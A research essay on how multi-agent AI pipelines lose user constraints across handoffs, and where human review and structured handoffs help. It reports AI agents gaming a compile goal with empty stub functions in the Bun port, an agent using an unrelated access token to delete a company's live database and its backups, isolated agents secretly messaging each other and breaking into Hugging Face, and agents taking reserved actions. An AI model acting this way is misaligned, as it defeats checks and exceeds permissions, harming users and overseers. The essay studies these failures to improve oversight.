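The popular reading cannot be right, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The independent teams failed 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often, which is within the task-level range of 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues give. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit from the number of agents. If $n$ agents each fail with probability $p$, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability at most $np$, which is $n$ times the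 rate for one agent. No team in the experiments had more than nine agents, and the main comparisons used at most four.

The trace-level factor also had no detectable main effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures ($p = 0.66$). The telephone post takes a second number from their paper, that agents' contexts overlap by only 34% after ten interactions, but this comes from their review of earlier research rather than their experiments.

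Context omissions are the study's closest measure of attenuation, and the results are evidence against the idea that more communication means more loss. Teams with an orchestrator had the lowest omission rate, at 8.3%, while agents that never communicated had about the same rate as a single agent. An orchestrator that sees all the results may catch something that one agent overlooked. But the measure covers omissions of any earlier fact, and Kim and colleagues did not track the user's constraints separately.

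Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, because agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. On a Minecraft crafting benchmark, where each step depends on the last, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with an orchestrator and 17.0% with independent agents. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Splitting a fixed budget also leaves each agent less of it for reasoning, so lost information can't be the only cause of the lower scores.

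Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, with huge variation. That average is equally poor support for the claim that handoffs generally ruin work and for adding agents by default.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models write more persuasive reasons, so other agents defer to them and early errors become harder to correct. It describes near-total agreement among large models and almost no correction. Both could be true if stronger models make fewer mistakes but are also less likely to correct one another's. The *EAIR* results, which include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, show at least that the failures still occur.

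### Large projects with a checkable goal

Some large projects run by dozens of agents succeeded in 2026, which suggests that not every long chain loses its instructions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, whose Claude models did the rewriting. The original had 535,496 lines of code. With as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once, the port took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

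The goal was to keep Bun's behaviour the same, and Bun already had a detailed test suite with more than a million assertions, or individual checks of the program's behaviour. Because the suite is written in TypeScript, the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. Willison (2026) calls this "a crucial enabling factor". Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, and he made sure that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

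The agents could also consult the original Zig files. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and the results became a written guide for the other agents. At least two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. An agent near the end of this process did not have to reconstruct the goal from another agent's summary, so the chance of recovering a lost requirement, as used in the compounding formula, was high at every step.

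Even so, the agents lost sight of the goal when they couldn't yet run the test suite. The code had to compile first, so Sumner asked them to "get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a unit of Rust code). Claude took this to mean that it could replace the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts empty functions, so the agents met a checkable goal without achieving its purpose. They also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject code that needed such a justification, and a few hours later the behaviour had stopped.

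That correction depended on a person who knew what the instruction was for. Sumner read the outputs and adjusted the workflows for most of the 11 days. The Bun port is therefore good evidence that many agents can keep to the intended goal when they have a strong test suite and an attentive engineer, but weaker evidence about chains whose output no one reads.

Google DeepMind's agents had an even more exact target when they proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorization into primes. The agents proved that one of the predicted averages, for a part of the group connected with the prime 5, is exactly 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of cooperating agents called Cogentic found the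 proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind also had the main theorems formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Lean protects a chain of agents against one kind of loss. If an agent drops a necessary condition from an intermediate result, Lean will reject a later step that relies on it. But Lean only checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, so it would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and Radar Digital lists this among the things mathematicians would want to inspect in the code.

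The formal statement may not have kept the agents on course during the search, since they could have found the proof first and formalized it afterwards. But the conjecture itself was easy to preserve because it is short and an average of "exactly 2" is hard to weaken without anyone noticing. Mathematicians have also known it for four decades, so an agent that lost the statement could probably have recalled it from training, which it could not have done with a private user's cap of 500 sellers.

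Mathematics also lets us compare proofs that a computer checks with proofs that only sound right. OpenAI first reported solving six of ten research problems, then reduced the number to five because one proof had a logical flaw, even though people had helped select the best outputs (InfoQ, 2026). In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), every proof had to pass the proof checker Lean. The strongest agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that alternated between writing and checking solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. The check seems to have mattered at least as much as the agent's sophistication.

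These successes show what is possible, but not how often such projects fail. Companies publish the projects that work, and nobody has counted the ambitious ports and proofs that were abandoned.

### Requirements that exist only in prose

Most requests come with no test suite, so when successive agents each add a reasonable-looking item to a plan, none of them gets an error message. *Your Agents Are Playing Telephone* describes a pipeline that turned an instruction to "build in 2 weeks" into a backlog of 40 items across four frameworks. It argues that no agent respected the deadline because the system never enforced it.

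A single request often contains both checkable and prose-only goals. For the furniture marketplace, a developer could write tests to check that the site rejects a 501st seller, blocks sign-ups without an invitation, and keeps the buyer's money with a third party until delivery. It's much harder to write a test for whether the site suits people who restore vintage furniture. Someone has to look at the site to judge that, preferably someone who knows restorers.

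The Bun port had the same mixture. The tests covered what the program did, but Sumner also wanted his team to be able to maintain the new code. He therefore asked for a close translation of the Zig original, so that the engineers would recognize its structure, and read much of the output himself. He found that asking the agents to limit memory use was not enough, so he had the operating system enforce the limits.

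Testing some requirements could make agents more likely to neglect the others. An agent that must pass a test has a reason to work on what the test covers, but less reason to work on a requirement that is untested or unwritten. The empty functions in the Bun port fit this pattern, but a single incident can't show how common it is. A controlled experiment could give agents the same request with and without tests for half of the constraints, then compare how often they meet the other half.

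### Counting constraints at every hop

Benchmarks usually score the final answer, which works well when the grader checks everything the user asked for. If the grader leaves out a requirement, the work can fail to meet it and still score high. The service agents in *EAIR* could finish the customer's case and still exceed the shared cap, and a score for completed cases would not have shown this. A final score can also hide damage that another step happened to contain, as the strict permission checks did in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. When the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which handoff was responsible.

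A per-hop measure would start from a list of the user's constraints and check each one after every handoff. For each constraint, the evaluator would record whether the text still states it correctly and, where an agent acts, whether the action respects it. Over many runs, this gives a loss rate and a recovery rate for each hop $k$:

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\text{runs that lose the constraint at hop } k}{\text{runs that had it before}} \qquad r_k = \frac{\text{runs that restore it at hop } k}{\text{runs that lacked it before}}$$

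Suppose 80 of 100 runs still have a constraint after the second hop and 85 have it after the third. The third agent may have dropped the constraint in 5 of the 80 runs and restored it in 10 of the other 20, a loss rate of about 6% and a recovery rate of 50%. The small net gain doesn't show either rate. The developer would want to know how that agent recovers constraints and why it sometimes drops them.

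The discount workflow in *EAIR* comes close to such a measure. The researchers checked each document the agents produced for five kinds of information. The table covers two of them: whether the company had approved the discount, and whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

| Document | Approval wrong | Submission wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First deal summary | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Customer database entry | 28.7% | 10.0% |
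| Sales forecast | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| Draft email | 22.0% | 16.8% |
| Final email | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| Second deal summary | 39.6% | 39.6% |

Errors about approval and errors about submission are nearly equally common in the final email, but the emails alone don't show that they arise differently. Errors about approval jump at the database entry and then stay roughly level, while errors about submission build up more gradually. The database field's fixed options may have no room for "the manager is in favour but the committee hasn't decided", so a developer might fix most of the approval errors by changing that one field. The submission errors would need fixes at several steps. Small differences between rows mean little because the later documents exist for fewer runs than the earlier ones.

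Doing this by hand for every run would be slow, but a model can do some of it. The *EAIR* auditing agent read the full records of 100 runs and flagged all 44 that contained a planted failure. It also reported something in 33 of the other 56, and a person would have to sort the real problems from the false alarms. Requiring the agent to cite steps made this sorting easier. The citations led to actual steps in the record for 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote its findings as free text.

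The list of constraints is the hardest part to automate. If a model extracts it from the request, that extraction is itself a handoff and can lose or soften a constraint before the measurement begins. A list made from the prompt will also leave out whatever the user meant but did not write.

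## What human review contributed and where it can be put back

In the older cycle, the person who wrote the prompt also compared the output with what they meant, corrected the prompt, and took responsibility for the result by deciding to use it. AI agents can do only some of this work.

### What another agent can take over

An agent that has the original prompt can check the work against everything in it, probably more patiently than a person would. For example, it can confirm that the furniture marketplace stops at 500 sellers. But suppose the owner also wants to choose the first sellers personally and never said so. A reviewing agent would see that the site sends invitations automatically, find nothing in the prompt that forbids it, and approve. It might guess the wish from the owner's old emails if it can read them, but otherwise it would have to ask.

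A person may not form some of their intentions until they see a draft. The artist who entered at least 624 prompts and revisions for one image probably did not begin with the final picture in mind. An agent could not have determined when to stop from a complete record of what he wanted at the start.

Correcting a prompt is partly clerical work. If a summary has dropped a ban on new vendors, an agent can copy it back from the original. The agent can also notice that two requirements conflict, but only the user can say which matters more.

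Approval screens often give people less room for correction than a chat does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that accept only a yes or no, others that also take comments, and a few that let a person edit the action before approving it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the supply-chain user rejects an order without giving a reason, the executor may try another new vendor.

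Taking responsibility means treating a problem as one's own to fix and answering for the result. A developer can give an agent the job and the authority to fix problems, but the company still has to answer to a customer whose data the agent exposes.

### When agents review agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents attends to a safety goal as well as a single agent does. In their main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

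Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

In one setup, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers used five models and ran each setup about 30 times per model.

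With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. According to the paper, the agents knew about both goals, so the safety goal seems to have lost force without disappearing from the text.

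The paper's explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. To look for it, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record, with quoted evidence, whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these things less often than the single agent.

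Across the five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They assigned the setups at random but only observed the behaviours, so the result suggests but does not prove that these behaviours caused the difference.

The explanation was much weaker on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. Teams again paid less attention to safety, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12.4-point gap, and that share was not quite statistically significant.

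The researchers then tried having agents check one another's work. They gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, had the coders review each other, or had the manager review everyone. Coders had to revise their work until the reviewer approved it. None of these worked reliably, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, possibly because reviewers still judged each coder's part separately, while the harm appeared only when all the parts ran together.

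The table shows how much the other main remedies raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points above the ordinary team. The first column gives the single agent's advantage for comparison.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
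| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

The manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with every coder. Using both was the most consistent remedy, while a group chat helped some models a lot and others not at all.

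The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a safety lead tested and fixed the program about as often as a single agent would. The document hardly changed how often teams did either, but it raised the score, perhaps because each coder made more cautious choices in their own part of the program.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but teams with an ethics lead who had authority over them wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so agents from other companies may behave differently.

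A higher safety score isn't necessarily closer to what the user wanted. In the sepsis task, the user had asked for two incompatible things, because catching more cases meant spending more money. With Mythos Preview, the team with a safety lead caught 19 points more of the cases than the single agent did. The agents had to guess how much extra spending was acceptable, but a person reviewing the plan could have seen the conflict and decided.

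### How people respond to agents' requests

People who approve agents' actions one at a time miss a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most users of its coding agent and published figures on human approvals in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic did not report how often users edited a request or a plan.

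Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

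Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The test also used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. A check can detect those without information about what a particular person intended, so its 89% result is weak evidence of how well it would detect an order from a new vendor.

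The rejection rate for plans is more encouraging. A plan shows much more of how the agent has interpreted the request than a single command does, so the user can compare that interpretation with what they meant.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let roughly 40% of the seven through.

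Another group first set standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things, and let through about 60% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Reviewers do better when they can see the original instruction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse.

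The researchers gave 80 people one of four approval screens and recorded 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
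| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The restriction and the log appeared together, so the study can't show which helped more. The difference between the last two screens is also uncertain, because the sample was small. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long over each decision as with the shortest description, so a company that wants better reviews will probably have to ask for fewer.

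### Whether human review can scale

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that companies now design agents in ways that weaken the human oversight those agents depend on. Overseers have to follow plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They spend most of their time approving things, and their attention drops. Over time, people who leave the work to agents may also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes.

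In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case in which the operator has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the models learn to write more of them, and later reviews get worse.

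The decline during Anthropic's test sessions supports the claim about attention. The evidence for lasting skill loss comes mostly from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, so it is weaker support for claims about people who oversee agents. The feedback loop is a prediction.

The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and the person has to keep up with a plan in progress. That difference is real, but people might still adapt by reviewing less often and more carefully.

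Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, having them take turns, and planting errors to test whether they are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. This could reduce bias, but the person who benefits from the work is often the one who knows what it was for. A reviewer from another department has to rely on the written request, much as an agent does.

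Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, would instead limit the number of agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), he argues that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that large swarms should be illegal. He cites an incident in which 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

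Davenport cites no study for the limit of ten. Sumner supervised as many as 64 copies of Claude during the Bun port while a test suite did much of the checking, so the workable number probably depends on how much of the work a person has to check themselves. A ban would also have drawbacks. Davenport himself mentions that a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

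Many security managers believe that people can't keep up with AI agents and should stop trying to review every action. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports this view from the RSAC security conference. Emma Smith, the head of information security at Vodafone, said that having people review everything is "just not going to scale" and that people should instead be "on the loop", supervising the process as a whole.

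Much of that discussion was about defence against cyberattacks, where an intruder can start moving through a network within 30 seconds. A delay of a few minutes matters far less when an agent is about to change a supplier. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August still wanted human oversight of high-risk actions.

People who supervise from a distance also need a way to intervene. In a poll described in ISACA's *RSA 2026*, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. Many companies seem to be giving up detailed review before they have a reliable way to stop their AI systems.

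Ethan Mollick doubts that people need to organize teams of agents. He had expected users to design these teams the way managers design a company, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) he concludes that AI can learn to organize work too. One of his examples is a music video that Claude made from a single prompt, with no feedback from him. A request that open gives a reviewer little to object to. An agent that divides work well may lose fewer constraints, but it still won't have the ones the user never mentioned.

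### Where to place a human gate

A human gate is a point in the chain where work stops until a person has reviewed it. Its position affects how many constraints reach the end of the chain and how much work agents do after constraints have been lost.

Take the earlier example in which each hop has a 3% chance of dropping a constraint, and suppose that a reviewer restores 80% of the constraints that are missing at the gate. Write $\varepsilon$ for the loss per hop and $\rho$ for the share that the reviewer restores. With a gate after hop $g$ in a chain of $n$ hops, the probability that a constraint survives to the end is

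$$S_g = (1-\rho)(1-\varepsilon)^n + \rho\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n-g}$$

The reviewer would notice a loss with probability $\rho$, in which case the constraint only has to survive the hops after the gate. Otherwise it has to survive every hop.

The table applies this calculation to ten hops and extends it to cases with several gates. The last column gives the average number of stages that agents complete without the constraint, assuming each hop adds one stage of work.

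| Position of the gates | Constraints in force at the end | Stages done without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 73.7% | 1.5 |
| After hop 1 | 75.6% | 1.3 |
| After hop 5 | 83.4% | 1.0 |
| After hop 10 | 94.7% | 1.5 |
| After hops 3, 6 and 9 | 94.9% | 0.7 |
| After hops 5 and 10 | 96.7% | 1.0 |

A single gate gives the best final result at the end of the chain, where no later hop can undo the repair, provided the reviewer is as effective there as in the middle. Reviewers may be less effective at the end because finished work is usually longer and a person may hesitate to reject something that looks complete. If the reviewer at the end restored only 37% of the missing constraints, the result would be no better than with a gate after hop five that restores 80%.

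An early gate can also save work. When a reviewer finds a missing constraint at the end, agents have on average completed almost six stages without it, compared with three when a reviewer finds it after hop five. If agents have to redo those stages, each loss caught at the final gate requires about twice as much rework.

Human review of an irreversible action has to happen before the action. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes what happened in April to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's live database along with its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. A review of the finished task would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

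Suppose an agent in the ten-hop chain takes an irreversible step just after hop five. The agent lacks the constraint in 14.1% of runs if there is no earlier gate, and in 2.8% if there is a gate immediately before the step. The gate after hop ten comes too late to reduce this risk, even though it gives the constraint the better overall survival rate.

The calculation gives little reason to review the plan after the first hop, but it assumes that every hop is equally risky. In Zeng's experiment with a weak model, converting a brief into JSON lost 20% of the facts in a single step. If the first hop in this chain lost 20% and the others 3%, a gate right after it would raise final survival from 61% to 73%. Plans are also short, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people are willing to reject them.

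Kowal recommends no more than three autonomous hops before a human gate, and a sign-off before money moves or anything becomes public. In the table, gates after hops three, six and nine produce a final result barely better than a single final gate does, because no one reviews the tenth hop. They do halve the work done without the constraint, but they require three reviews instead of one, and a reviewer with more to approve may not keep catching 80% of the losses.

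People seem to like checks during the work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end. People may pay more attention to a check they find useful, although this preference doesn't show that the participants caught more errors.

Some engineers already decide when to require human approval by how serious a mistake would be. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he lets the automated check handle all of his own coding work and looks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he turns the approval requests back on and reads each review himself.

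## Ways to keep the original instruction in force

At a human gate, a person can restore an instruction that agents have weakened. Developers can also change the chain so that agents lose fewer constraints or do less harm after losing one. Each change has a drawback, usually that the system uses more tokens or refuses some useful work.

### Forwarding the original request

The simplest change is to have the harness attach the user's request, word for word, to everything an agent receives. Because no model rewrites the request, an agent whose brief leaves out the cap of 500 sellers can still find it there. This addresses omission, and it makes replacement less likely because the agent has fewer gaps to fill with its own defaults. It also adds few tokens. If ten agents each read a 200-token request once, the total is 2,000.

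The best evidence for forwarding the original instruction comes from mathematics experiments by Bu and colleagues, in which it recovered much of the accuracy that pipelines had lost. But user requests, unlike mathematics problems, are often incomplete or change later.

Cognition illustrates the difficulty with the example of an orchestrator that has to build a Flappy Bird clone. It asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Giving it a copy of the original request would probably have prevented that mistake. The two sub-agents could still choose clashing visual styles, though, because the request doesn't describe a style and neither can see the other's work.

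Cognition recommends sharing full traces, the complete record of what earlier agents read and did. This doesn't help two agents that start at the same moment, since neither has made any choices for the other to read. Full traces also make the context long, and Shen and colleagues found that agents broke an old rule more often after a long conversation. A reasonable compromise is to forward everything the user wrote, including later corrections, and keep the rest in files that agents can open.

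Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory at the start, because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also suggests letting sub-agents store their results in files and pass back only a reference, to limit what it calls the "game of telephone".

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when every agent can write to a shared store, agents may duplicate one another's work or keep responding to each other's notes without getting closer to an answer. A file that holds only the user's request, and that no agent can edit, should avoid most of these problems.

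Forwarding the user's instruction gives less protection against a brief that weakens it. An agent may receive both the user's rule and a brief that describes the rule as a formality, and it then has to decide which to trust. The harness should include an instruction that the user's words take precedence over the brief.

### Writing constraints as fields

A developer can also have agents pass constraints in a fixed form, separate from the rest of the brief. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, restoring four such fields (stop status, prerequisite, owner and fallback) eliminated forbidden actions. For the furniture marketplace, the planner could give the designer a record like this one:

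| The user's words | What they rule out | How to check | What to do if it isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invite-only" | Any way to register without an invitation | Try to register without one | Keep registration closed |
| "escrow payments" | Paying the seller before the deal is complete | Place a test order and see who holds the money | Leave checkout switched off |
| "at most 500 sellers at launch" | A 501st seller account | Try to add one | Stop accepting sellers |
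| "people who restore vintage furniture" | Unclear: a condition of entry, or only the audience? | None yet | Ask the user before designing the sign-up page |

The record should also name the user as the only person who can change these conditions. The last row passes on a doubt that an ordinary summary would probably present as a decision.

Keeping the user's exact words matters because small differences in wording can change what an agent may do. *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026), a system that checks outgoing web requests for private information, extracts each restriction together with the words that support it. In one of its examples, "Send the question without my number", the agent may send an edited message. It may not send anything if the instruction is "Do not send this request". A summary could easily reduce both instructions to "protect the user's privacy".

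In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested records of this kind on invented company tasks, such as granting access to IT systems. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn rule that the agents should ignore. Only the orchestrator read the request. It briefed two worker agents, and another agent merged their proposals into a decision.

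For each record, the orchestrator copied the sentence that stated a requirement and added a condition that a program could test, such as two settings adding up to no more than a certain number. The software discarded any record whose quotation did not appear in the request and added a digital signature to the rest, so that later changes could be detected. It then tested the final decision against every condition. If the decision failed, the merging agent had one chance to correct it. After a second failure, the system took no action.

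The table shows the results for the small model Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks, with nobody attacking the system.

| Handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Signed records, checked by a program | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
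| Signed records based on the correct requirements | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

JSON alone made little difference. Chen and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues had also found that JSON did not reliably beat free text. The check prevented most of the bad decisions, but it did so by refusing to act. Signed records did not produce more correct decisions than plain JSON.

The remaining violations came from the orchestrator's mistakes in writing the records, since they disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct requirements. Signing a record doesn't correct these mistakes, and unsigned records led to violations just as often.

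Structured handoffs did help when another agent compressed each handoff to 120 words. The violation rate rose from 62.5% to 75% with free text but didn't change with JSON or signed records.

The records did worse than JSON with two other models, tested on 36 tasks each. With gpt-oss-20b, 11.1% of runs broke a requirement when using signed records and 2.8% when using JSON. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Each difference is only three tasks. But gpt-oss-20b also made correct decisions 33 percentage points less often with unsigned records than with JSON, which is hard to dismiss. A model that already passes on requirements well may lose more than it gains from a rigid format.

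Some constraints can't be tested at the point where an agent acts. An agent that approves one seller's account may not know how many sellers there are, so it can't test a constraint that depends on the total. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires the system to test such a constraint at the level closest to the action that still has the necessary information, and never to drop it silently. Testing takes more work deeper in the chain, because an agent three levels down might inherit a dozen constraints and have to test them all before it acts.

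### One agent or many

A developer can also use fewer handoffs, since each one may lose part of the instruction. In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. One of them, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that a single agent should normally do all the work in one continuous context. For very long tasks, it suggested using a separate model to compress the history.

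Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent has several sub-agents search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test.

The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic's sub-agents searched and reported to a lead agent, which had received the user's question and combined their findings. The company said that tasks in which all the agents need the same context were a poor fit for multiple agents, and that most coding has less work that can be done in parallel than research does. Cognition likewise saw a use for sub-agents that only answer a well-defined question.

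The 90.2% figure also doesn't isolate the benefit of having several agents. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens, the single agent usually did at least as well.

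In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system, the lead agent's briefs also failed to convey the full intent of the request. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

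Both companies have since qualified their advice. In January, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommended starting with one agent. Some teams had spent months on elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. According to the paper, several agents usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task.

It also advised developers to divide work by the context each part needs rather than by job title. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The furniture pipeline divides its work in nearly the same way. If it followed this advice, one agent would plan, design and build the sign-up feature, and the word "invite-only" would stay in that agent's context throughout.

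Cognition, by contrast, has moved towards using several agents. In April, Walden Yan (2026), who also wrote the company's earlier post, reported in *Multi-Agents* that some systems with several agents now work, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others search, advise or review. Cognition has also released a manager agent that splits up large tasks and briefs other copies of Devin. Yan says such managers tended to give overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and to assume that the other agents could see what they could see.

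Yan found that Cognition's review agent works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which seems to count against forwarding. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes. Because it starts fresh, it doesn't have to process hours of history and can question the user's own instructions. But a reviewer without the request can't determine that a marketplace should be closed to the public. Cognition has the coding agent, which has the user's instructions, decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

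These are reports from companies that sell agents, mostly without published data. *MasDrift* provides a controlled comparison on 600 office tasks. In each task, the agents had to prepare something but needed the user's approval for certain actions. In one, they were told to validate vendor payments and draft a batch without issuing any payment. They had the tools to draft and to issue payments. The table gives averages for five models.

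| Arrangement | Finished the required work | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Network of equal agents | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervision | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The third level wasn't worth adding because it raised completed work by half a point and unauthorized actions by eight points. Networks of eight equal agents did no worse than networks of two, so the number of agents wasn't the cause. The tests changed depth, the number of handoffs and the use of tools together, so they can't separate those effects.

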